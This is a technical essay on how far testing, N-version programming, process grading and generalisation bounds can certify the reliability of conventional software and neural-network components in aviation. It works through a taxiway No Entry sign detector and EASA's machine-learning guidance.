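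Those figures also assume that the fitted line holds for another eleven orders of magnitude, which the data give little reason to expect. Most of the fall in the failure rate came in the first three stages. From the third stage to the sixth, each repair cut the rate by only about a third. At that pace, A1 would need more than 60 further repairs, not the 17 that the line predicts.

One would expect a slowdown, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

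### Slow systems and fast simulators

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If testing one input takes time R, and P is the permitted failure probability for a mission of t hours, then

expected test time ≈ R × K × t ÷ P.

So a system that receives fewer inputs needs fewer tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the ten-hour requirement stays the same, a system that handles one input a second still needs 114,000 years of testing. The time drops to 32 years at one input an hour, 16 months at one a day, and 16 days at one a month.

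They doubted that this would help with flight control. A flight-control program has to handle at least about ten inputs a second. Systems with a slower cycle usually do more computing on each input, so R rises as K falls. The tester must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

Some of these objections may not apply to a learned component tested in a simulator. The braking-distance network, for example, may need to produce only one estimate per landing, and its physics model, which also provides the correct answers, could complete a billion runs in the 12 days estimated earlier. Even for a fast control system, time alone no longer makes testing infeasible, because a thousand machines that each simulate flight a thousand times faster than real time would cover a billion hours in six weeks.

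The result then depends on the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and granted that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They added that doubts about the test equipment and the method for checking the answers now matter more. For example, suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that their simulator includes every condition that could make the network fail. A billion runs without failure barely reduce the remaining 0.1% doubt, because a simulator that lacked the dangerous condition would produce the same result. Under Butler and Finelli's exception, a team can therefore show that a network agrees with its simulator to one part in a billion, which is a weaker claim than that the network is this reliable in flight.

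### What a clean record entitles one to believe

Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, under realistic conditions, and nobody knows anything else about it. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives it an even chance of surviving another t hours. One way to get this result is to treat the failure rate as unknown and every value as equally plausible at the start. After t clean hours, the probability of surviving a further s hours is

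t ÷ (t + s),

which is one half when s equals t. A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more. They give about one chance in 75,000 of getting through the 75 million hours that a fleet of a thousand aircraft might fly.

A team that has built similar systems knows more than nothing, and it can express this as a prior belief, the probability it gives to each failure rate before the test. With a convenient mathematical form for that belief, it counts as b extra clean hours, and the probability becomes

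(b + t) ÷ (b + t + s).

For the software to have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure after a thousand-hour test, b must be 999,999,000. The team must already be practically certain of the conclusion, because the test contributes only a millionth of the required billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that a feasible amount of testing can't take anyone from a modest belief in the software's reliability to confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

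There is one kind of strong prior belief that makes sense for conventional software, which is that the program contains no faults at all. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence for this "probability of perfection" and not for any particular failure rate. A short calculation gives an idea of how much perfection would have to be believed. If the program is imperfect, the failure rate that does the most damage to the claim after T clean hours is 1/T, because higher rates would probably have shown themselves. The chance of failure in the next hour is then at most about

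(probability of imperfection) ÷ (2.7 × T).

To claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ after a thousand hours of testing without a failure, the team must have been 99.9997% sure before the test that the software was perfect. After a million failure-free hours, 99.7% would be enough. That is still a lot of confidence to have in a large program, but proofs and reviews could conceivably support it.

Statistical testing is still useful when the required reliability is lower. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail on up to one demand in a thousand, because other protections, including a hard-wired system, backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that statistical testing eventually demonstrated that figure with high confidence. About 4,600 independent demands without a failure would give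 99% confidence.

### Separately written versions

Hardware engineers reach very small failure probabilities by multiplying larger ones, and N-version programming was an attempt to do the same with software. Several teams write a program to the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system acts on the majority answer.

Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions of a program, each of which fails on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, the probability that the system fails within an hour is 1.08 × 10⁻⁸. Without independence, that hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

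*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a 1984 test by Knight and Leveson of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million more inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average failure probability was 0.0007. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

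Copying doesn't explain this, since the common failures that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved versions from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Programmers working separately found the same parts of the problem hard.

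Proponents of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, objected that classroom programmers working under loose rules had not done real N-version programming, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that the critics' own six-version experiment had used only 1,000 inputs and that its published papers contained neither failure rates nor a test of independence. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, in which the researchers, including one of the critics, also rejected independence. The objection about students has some merit, but it also applies to the critics' experiments.

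Majority voting still reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 70 inputs in 100,000 for a single version to about 4 for three versions voting together. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced the rate by a factor of several hundred, to about one input in a million. A later analysis of the same data by the software researcher Les Hatton put the improvement at only a factor of five to nine. Either improvement might be worth having, but neither would bring a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ close to 10⁻⁹.

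Even a better experiment could not settle whether very reliable programs fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably produce no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is over 300 times too low. To rule out this error, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which is as much work as testing the whole system to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

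Most projects didn't write extra versions because of the cost, but language models have now made them cheap. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. Cheap versions are easier to test in bulk, but they can still share mistakes, and versions from one language model may well share more of them than versions written by 27 students.

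### Grading the process

Testing, growth models and voting could not establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, so civil aviation kept its development assurance levels, which grade how developers work. RTCA, the American body that publishes DO-178C, warns in that document against inferring a failure rate from a level. RTCA also gives no guidance there on predicting reliability from development data, because it lacked confidence in the available methods.

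Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend this position in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They object that the usual statistical model gives a program the same chance of failing each time it runs. Many programs keep a memory of earlier runs. If one contains a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, the first 65,535 runs will succeed and the next will certainly fail. A program that mishandles 29 February can run perfectly for almost four years.

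Their positive case rests on the service record. In nearly 30 years, investigators have not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under DO-178B or its successor and failed to implement its requirements. Where software did contribute to accidents, it usually met its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements called for full nose-down trim after a sensor failure. Daniels and Tudor therefore want more effort put into requirements and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company makes a formal-methods tool.

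The safety record of commercial jets is some evidence that their software is reliable. About 27,000 were in service when Daniels and Tudor wrote, and at 3,000 hours a year each, they would fly about 80 million hours a year. If the relevant software has flown a billion hours without a fatal coding error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour on the average rate of such errors, which is close to the target. But this average pools many programs on many aircraft types. It also leaves out faulty requirements, which can cause a crash even when the code implements them correctly.

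Littlewood and Strigini replied that thirty years of experience is statistical evidence, and that it became available only after massive use. To apply it to a new aircraft before its first flight, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that earlier systems had consistently met 10⁻⁹ and that the prescribed process was the reason. Testers who never sample the counter and leap-year states have made a textbook mistake, which is no argument against sampling. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise objects that the examples violate the conditions for using the Bernoulli model.

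Both sides accept that testing can't demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in advance. They disagree about what a regulator may conclude from a careful process. Littlewood and Strigini think it counts for something, but they say nobody knows how much, because industry has collected little evidence on how well the practices work. In 2011 they complained that nobody even records how often a "proved" property of a program later turns out to be false. On the evidence of these exchanges, the critics are right that a grade does not yield a failure probability. Daniels and Tudor can fairly answer that the critics have no method for obtaining one either, and that aircraft software has so far been very safe.

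### What a trained network lacks

The case for grading depends on the software having several properties, most of which a trained network lacks. Nobody can trace the network's parameters to written requirements, so labelled examples serve as the specification, and Zhao notes that the labels can be wrong.

Conventional programs and neural networks also differ in how they are repaired. In one of Knight and Leveson's versions, a single wrong index made the program fail 1,297 times in a million, and changing one letter fixed it. Retraining a network alters many parameters at once and may introduce errors on images it used to get right.

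The argument from perfection fails for a network that has given even one wrong answer in testing. A team may reasonably hope that a small, proved program has no faults, and a clean record strengthens that hope, but the network is already known to be imperfect. Any remaining argument must be about how often it fails, which again requires 1/δ samples. The thirty-year service record can't support that argument, because it comes from conventional code.

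Daniels and Tudor's objection to statistics applies less to many networks than to ordinary programs. They concede that a constant failure probability might be a sound assumption for a simple safety interlock with no memory. A network that judges each image afresh has no memory either, so if testers draw the images independently from the conditions of use, a constant failure probability describes its failures well. A learned component can therefore be easier to treat statistically than flight-control code, even though it is harder to assure through its development process.

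Zhao applies the older reliability theory to language models, which are a harder case. The failure probability is again a sum over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, so it depends on who is using the model. GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on two reading-comprehension test sets. It would fail about 9% of the time for a user whose questions all resembled the first set, and about 45% of the time for one whose questions all resembled the second. A language model may also give different answers to two phrasings of the same request, whereas a programmer can make a calculator ignore spaces, so that one test covers every spacing of the same sum.

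Zhao's worked example is a customer-support model that handles billing disputes. The hypothetical criterion is that the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation must be below 2.5%. If the conversations were independent and the judge of failures made no mistakes, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough. Conversations that share a customer or a service outage carry less information, so the real number would be higher. A change to the model, its instructions or the documents it retrieves can also invalidate the old evidence, and the developers may have to test again.

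## A taxiway sign detector: from a system target to an error rate per image

Before developers can test a learned component against a failure rate, they need a target rate. Pai derives one from the safety objective for an emergency braking system that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The objective is moderate and the system examines each sign twelve times, so in theory a network that misses one image in ten is good enough. This result depends heavily on how the misses are distributed across encounters.

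### Dividing the budget

The system has a forward-facing camera, a neural network that searches each image for a No Entry sign, and conventional code that checks whether the network found one in enough of the images. If so, a controller warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the signs, and the alert is a backup in case something distracts them. A missing or false alert is therefore only a minor failure condition, for which the severity table allows a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

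The same kind of detector would need a stricter design assurance level for some other uses. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, assigns a runway sign classifier level D when it only informs the pilot and level C when it can also stop the aircraft. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) lists level A or B for autonomous taxiing, depending on the aircraft category.

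Pai uses a fault tree to find the network's share of the 10⁻³. The alert can malfunction because of the warning display, a random hardware failure or the sign detection, which may report a sign that isn't there or miss one that is. Any one of these faults is enough to cause a malfunction, so their probabilities add up, and the analyst has to divide the budget among the faults. Pai leaves errors in conventional code out of the tree, as is usual, but includes the network's errors.

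The numbers come from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. They allot 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, which is a tenth of what the objective allows over an average flight of four hours. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the allowance is halved:

4 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Pai calls this a limit per taxi operation, but it makes most sense as a limit per encounter with a sign, because it has already been divided by two to account for the two signs. It allows one missed sign in 5,000.

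Pai keeps these figures but corrects the tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but an alert can also fail to appear when every part of the system is running.

### Six detections in twelve images

The number of images depends on the stopping distance. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 15.4 metres a second, and the system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, which is enough for twelve images at ten a second.

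The code confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. This is a k-of-n rule, with k = 6 and n = 12. The system therefore fails when seven or more images are misses. If each image is a miss with probability p, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution and

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1−p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

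where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. For p = 0.1 the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other five bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. That is a quarter of the limit. The whole limit is used up at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% in testing, which leaves some margin.

Dmitriev and colleagues approximated the binomial distribution with a Poisson distribution and accepted a miss rate of up to 19% with a threshold of five detections. Under the exact binomial formula, that design has a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, twice the limit.

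A lower threshold makes missed signs rarer but false alarms more likely. Pai hasn't yet modelled false alarms, and says this makes the requirements too optimistic.

Even a 10% miss rate can be hard to achieve. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports a small runway detector that missed 22% of the runways in its test set. Detecting runways is a different task, but a sign detector with the same miss rate would fail in about 0.7% of encounters, 33 times the limit, even if its misses were independent.

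### What 26,393 images certify

To decide how many test images the developers need, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality:

n ≥ ln(2/β) ÷ (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured miss rate and the true one, and β is the probability that a random test set produces a larger gap. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the distance between 10% and 12.4%, and β at 10⁻³. These values require 26,393 independent images. If the network misses no more than 10% of them, the developers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is at most 11.2%. If misses are independent, the failure probability is then about 10⁻⁴ per encounter, half the limit.

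Pai picked β to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but β, like Ducoffe's 10⁻⁹, has no bearing on the failure rate itself. The inequality also assumes that the developers finished training before they drew the images, so by itself it can't determine how large the training set should be, although Pai suggests using it for that too.

As Pai notes, a normal approximation would require fewer images. For the same ε and β, it gives about 6,800. Developers who accepted 95% confidence and used the whole gap up to 12.4% would need only about 600 images, with no more than 60 misses.

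Another option is to test the system directly and count the signs it fails to confirm. A zero-failure test for a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 encounters at 95% confidence, or 34,500 at Pai's 99.9%. At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters take 7,500 flights. Even a system that fails in 5 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, a quarter of the limit, would pass the 15,000-encounter test only 47% of the time.

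So the image test seems to take about 1/25 of the effort at the same confidence. But it measures only how often the network misses the sign in a single image. Suppose that in one encounter in a thousand the sign is so dirty that the network misses it in every image. The system then fails at five times the permitted rate. In a test with 26,393 images from separate encounters, about 26 would show such signs. The network would also miss about 2,600 ordinary signs, so the total would look acceptable. The encounter test would very probably expose the problem, since it would include about 15 of the dirty signs.

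### The same rule at stricter targets

The binomial formula is not limited to minor failures. The table below applies the six-in-twelve rule to every severity grade, with missed signs given the same share of each objective as in Pai's example.

| Severity | Limit per encounter | Miss rate allowed per image, if misses are independent | Encounters for a zero-failure test at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
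| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.4% | 15,000 |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1% | 1.5 million |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1% | 150 million |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6% | 15 billion |

Each step down the table makes the limit a hundred times stricter but only halves the permitted miss rate. The system fails only if at least seven images are misses, so its failure probability is roughly proportional to p⁷, and halving p divides that probability by more than a hundred.

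A miss rate of 2% per image gives a failure probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per encounter, just below one in a billion. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 2%, the developers need only 149 independent images without a miss. Testing the one-in-a-billion target directly would take three billion encounters. The number of samples falls by a factor of about 20 million because the developers assume that the twelve images in an encounter fail independently.

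### When every image fails together

Suppose that in a fraction c of encounters some condition, such as glare or a dirty sign, makes the network miss every image. In the remaining encounters the misses are independent, and the binomial formula gives a failure probability B. Then

P(sign not confirmed) = c + (1−c) · B ≥ c.

Improving the network or taking more images reduces B, but neither changes c. With a 2% miss rate in ordinary encounters and c at one in a million, the system fails about once in a million encounters, a thousand times more often than the binomial formula alone gives. The failure rate would be almost exactly the same if the network were perfect in every ordinary encounter.

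To certify one in a billion, the developers must therefore show that c is below one in a billion. That again takes three billion encounters, because twelve images of the same dirty sign give only one observation of c. At two signs per flight, that is 1.5 billion flights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives a figure of roughly forty million commercial flights a year, so the test would need every commercial flight in the world for about 37 years.

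Detectors do fail in this way. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) studied software that follows cars from one sensor reading to the next. They describe a black car that the detector had followed for some time and then missed in three consecutive readings, probably because the car was far away and its paint absorbed the laser light. If a tracker assumed that misses were independent and occurred 5% of the time, three in a row would lower its estimated probability that the car was real from 99.9% to 11%. Motro and Ghosh instead gave each object a hidden state, detectable or not, that tends to persist. With that change the estimate was still 87.5% after the three misses, and tracking improved for all three detectors they tried. The fraction c is the share of encounters in which the sign stays undetectable throughout.

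EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, distinguishes two kinds of network error on successive frames. Some errors are isolated and disappear when a single pixel changes, so the next frame is no more likely than usual to fail. Others occur in runs because the aircraft is somewhere that the training data covered poorly or where the task is harder. Average error rates can hide these weak regions, so EASA wants developers to also check the averages over subsets of the operating conditions.

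The system can exceed its failure limit even if the network misses only some of the images in the weak region. Suppose it rains in a tenth of encounters, the network misses 28% of images in rain and 8% otherwise, and misses are independent within each kind of weather. The average miss rate is exactly the permitted 10%, but the system fails in 2.7% of encounters in rain. Over all weather it fails in about 0.27%, which is 13 times the limit and more than 50 times the rate calculated from the average miss rate alone.

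Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to a single failure probability for this reason. They split the operational design domain into situations, such as rain with high wind at night, estimate the failure probability in each, and weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs. For the sign detector, this would reveal the trouble with rain. But the method separates only the conditions that somebody has thought to list. Within each situation, it still treats failures as random trials with a constant probability, so a dirty sign on a dry, calm afternoon would get the same failure probability as a clean one.

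### How Pai defends the assumption

Pai concedes that the images are not independent, since they come one after another from the same camera, but argues that the binomial model may be used only to set requirements, not to verify them. Developers must test the finished component on realistic, correlated image sequences against every requirement, including the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

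That is a sound way to divide the work, but it means the easier image test can't replace the harder one. To verify the original limit by testing alone, the developers still need about 15,000 encounters.

Pai also argues that random misses fall between the best case, where the network is right on every image, and the worst, where it is consistently wrong, so a component verified to meet the requirements will also meet the safety objective. This holds only because the requirements include the limit per taxi operation. The 10% limit per image is not enough on its own. At a 10% miss rate, the twelve images in an encounter average 1.2 misses, and a failed encounter has at least seven, so up to 1.2 ÷ 7, or 17%, of encounters can fail without violating the image requirement. If misses were independent, 0.005% would fail.

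Pai also assumes that a working, well-calibrated camera records the scene faithfully and that no other sign could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. The result holds only if operating conditions don't drift from those in the test data. The analysis doesn't yet cover robustness to disturbed images.

### Separate channels, same fog

Designers can try to make misses more independent by using different cameras and different software. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, do this for driverless freight trains. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel sees one. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, both miss 0.04², or 0.16%. The train carries three such modules and brakes if they disagree, so an obstacle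 gets past only when all three miss it. With two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day, the calculated rate of dangerous misses is

(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

far below their limit of 10⁻⁷.

Gleirscher and colleagues name fog, snow and sandstorms as the common cause of failure they cannot design out. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become featureless and stop the train. For less obvious causes, they propose a statistical test of whether two channels rely on the same pixels. The test could expose channels that work alike, but it doesn't measure how often they miss the same obstacle. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle at most about once in 800,000 obstacles. Showing that by testing would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

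*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. It has three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each with its own network. The network the paper considers had a mean squared error of 15.7 on night images, against 2.7 to 3.7 in the other three conditions. Having three cameras protects against one broken lens, but not against darkness, which affects all three at once. The test set had 26,396 images, three more than Pai asks for, but they all came from one simulated runway, so they amount to far fewer independent samples.

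Testing alone could still show that the sign detector meets its target. With a 10% miss rate in ordinary encounters, c has to stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and about 20,000 encounters without a common failure would show that at 95% confidence. A direct test of the whole system needs only 15,000, so the decomposition doesn't shorten the final test. It helps earlier in development, when the developers can compare thresholds on paper, reject a poor network after a few hundred images, and reserve the long test for a design that will probably pass. For a catastrophic failure condition, these early steps would take no more effort, but the final test would be too long to run.

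## Aviation guidance for machine learning: bounds, exclusions and process

Companies are already asking aviation regulators to approve learned components, although no practical test can show that a component meets the strictest failure targets. EASA has responded with a long list of objectives for building and testing neural networks, and its March 2024 guidance excludes them for now from the two most critical grades. The FAA has written fewer rules and agrees with each applicant on what evidence is needed. Both regulators want to start with functions whose failure would do limited harm, which are also the functions for which a developer could realistically collect enough data.

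### Learning assurance

Developers of critical software normally have to show that their tests exercised every part of the code. A neural network can pass this check with a single test case because every input runs through all of its neurons, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that are likely to apply for certification themselves. They also cite an earlier joint report by two standards bodies, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, which concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

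EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which requires developers to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on data it has never seen. EASA called the second requirement the main challenge in draft guidance that Aviation Today (2021) quoted.

EASA worked out the approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural-network avionics. Their first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and studied a camera system that guides an aircraft to landing. The second ended in May 2021 and studied a camera system for spotting other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second project.

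The first project produced a W-shaped development process. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements down the left side and the matching tests up the right, and the W adds a second V for the learning. Developers collect and divide the data, choose a type of network and a measure of error, train the network, and evaluate it on test data not used in training. Then they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion did not change its performance. The last step is an independent check that they used the data correctly throughout.

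A safety analyst needs the error rate measured on test data, and a team can easily make that measurement unreliable. Cima and colleagues accept that a team may compare several networks on one test set, but only under careful control, since the best result may be due to luck. If a team can pick any of 20 networks after seeing the results, it has to divide its 5% chance of a wrong conclusion among all 20. A zero-failure test then requires ln(20/0.05)/δ cases, or about 6/δ, compared with about 3/δ for one network. A team that studies the failures and retrains has a harder problem, because it can't list its alternatives in advance. EASA warns that retraining in this way may invalidate the test set, in which case the team has to collect a new one.

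### Bounds based on the network's complexity

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It is guidance for early applicants and does not bind anyone. Under objective LM-04, applicants should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error rate on the development data and its error rate in operation, and a generalisation bound is an upper limit ε on that gap which holds with confidence 1−β:

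P(gap < ε) > 1 − β.

The objective comes with no required value for either ε or β, so an applicant has to agree them with EASA.

EASA's example of such a bound comes from a line of work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began in 1971. It depends on the number of training cases, n, and on a measure of complexity, d, called the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the network could reproduce every possible set of labels, given the right parameters. A more complex network can memorise more, so good results on its training data say less about new data. With confidence 1−β,

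gap < √{[d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/β)] ÷ n}.

For common kinds of neural network, d is roughly as large as the number of parameters or larger. For a small image network with d equal to one million, ten million training images give a bound of 0.55, so a network that made no errors in training might still be wrong on up to 55% of new images. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require about 124 billion images.

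The bound is loose because training uses the data to choose the network, so the formula has to cover every network that training might have chosen, including those that only memorised the images. EASA also concludes from the first Daedalean project that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it doesn't rule out sharper bounds in future.

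EASA mentions compression as a possible improvement, since a simpler network has a lower d. The data requirement falls in proportion, so cutting d a hundredfold, to 10,000, would reduce the 124 billion images to 1.24 billion, still for a gap of one percentage point. Because the bound contains a square root, the number of samples required grows with the inverse square of the gap. For a gap of 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, the term ln(1/β)/n alone requires 30 billion cases, even if the complexity term were zero.

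In the meantime, EASA allows applicants to derive the bound from a test set, citing work by the machine learning researcher Kenji Kawaguchi. Model complexity doesn't affect this bound, because the network is fixed before anyone looks at the test data and the bound has to hold only for that network. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough for a gap of one percentage point at 95% confidence, while the VC formula requires about eight million times as many. EASA notes that the applicant then needs a large test set in addition to the training set.

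A bound from a test set is an ordinary estimate of a failure probability from held-out cases, so the applicant again needs about 1/δ of them. A bound from complexity theory would have been valuable because it could, in principle, turn training data into a guarantee. Relying on a test-set bound also weakens another of EASA's objectives, LM-14, under which applicants verify the promised bound on the test set. If the bound came from that same set, the verification adds nothing, and an independent check would take a second large set.

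### From a test result to a failure probability

EASA asks for a conservative estimate of each failure probability in SA-01-7, one of its "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods it expects to accept. Under SA-01-8, the applicant takes the error measured in development and adds the generalisation gap as a margin:

error in operation ≤ measured error + margin.

An applicant first lists the ways the component can fail and chooses a metric for each that reflects the hazard. An average error in metres, for instance, would be a poor metric if only errors above 40 metres are dangerous. The applicant then measures the error, adds the margin and converts the result into a failure probability. Next, the applicant works out how the conventional code around the network changes that probability, as Pai did for a rule that needs six detections in twelve images. Finally, the applicant looks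 for regions of the operating conditions where errors are unusually high and deals with them separately. If the margin is too large, EASA suggests constraining the learning process to get a tighter bound or changing the system's design.

The choice of margin can greatly change the failure probability used in the safety analysis. Suppose a network fails on 3 of 100,000 independent test cases, a measured rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 × 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, so the safety analyst would have to use a failure probability about 130 times the measured one. The exact binomial limit for three failures is 7.75 × 10⁻⁵, about one-fiftieth of the Hoeffding result. Hoeffding's margin is the same size whether the measured error is 50% or zero, so an applicant who follows SA-01-8 should use a margin that shrinks with the error rate.

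EASA cautions that any such bound holds only for almost all data sets and limits the error averaged over all inputs. That average can hide poor performance in some conditions, such as rain for the sign detector. EASA also acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analyses is challenging and needs further investigation.

### Uncertainty left to the process

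EASA distinguishes aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, for example when the training data missed part of the operational design domain or the developers described that domain incompletely. Under SA-01-5, applicants account for aleatory uncertainty conservatively in any quantitative assessment. They address epistemic uncertainty through the learning assurance objectives, so it does not enter the calculation.

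The distinction is not clean, because the generalisation bound is itself one of those objectives and SA-01-8 feeds it back into the calculation. A random test set also limits how common the conditions that developers overlooked can be. If 10,000 independent cases from real operation produce no failure, then at 95% confidence, all the undiscovered conditions that make the network fail together account for at most about 3 in 10,000 cases. That leaves the process to deal with anything rarer, and with the possibility that the test cases were not a fair sample of operation.

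For a catastrophic failure condition, nearly all of the relevant risk lies in that remainder. A dirty sign that makes the network fail once in a million encounters would probably appear in neither the training data nor the test data. Sensor noise, which EASA does want in the calculation, matters far less at that level because designers can reduce its effect by taking several images.

The process objectives do make such gaps less likely. Applicants must define the operating conditions parameter by parameter, show that their data cover them, test corner cases and inputs from outside the domain, and measure performance for every pair of parameters. Suppose the domain has ten parameters, such as rain, sun angle and runway surface, with five values each. It then has 1,125 pairs of values, which a few dozen well-chosen test cases can cover, but almost ten million complete combinations. A network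 that fails only when rain, low sun and a worn surface coincide could pass every pairwise test.

Coverage also conflicts with random sampling. A test set with many fog, snow and night cases helps find weaknesses, but its raw failure rate doesn't estimate the failure rate in service, where fog is uncommon. The analyst has to weight each condition's failure rate by how often the condition occurs in service, or keep a separate random sample for the estimate. EASA's objectives call for both coverage and a conservative probability, so a careful applicant would probably end up with two test sets.

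EASA normally expects test data from the real world, with synthetic data as a supplement. It makes an exception for surrogate models, such as the Airbus braking network, whose test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model.

### Which levels testing can reach

Under SA-01-1, EASA will at first reject learned components that contain any item at development assurance level A or B, because there is little operational experience with its guidance and some of the objectives that apply at the highest levels lack acceptable methods. It promises to revisit the limit once that experience exists. An applicant also may not lower the level of an item inside a learned component on the grounds that other items protect it.

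The limit depends on how severe a failure would be, not on how autonomous the system is. EASA grades autonomy on a separate scale, from assistance to advanced automation, and warns that even an application that only assists the pilot may be safety-critical. The exclusion is broader in air traffic management than on board aircraft. EASA rules out the two highest software assurance levels for air traffic management, and its comparison table lists the second of these alongside level C, which it accepts in aircraft.

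The exclusion falls close to the point where testing becomes impractical, although EASA does not present it as a matter of sample size. The table assumes a zero-failure test at 95% confidence, with a hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity | Usual assurance level | Objective per flight hour | Hours without failure | Time for a hundred aircraft | Learned component accepted in Issue 02 |
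|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days | Yes |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year | Yes |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years | No |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years | No |

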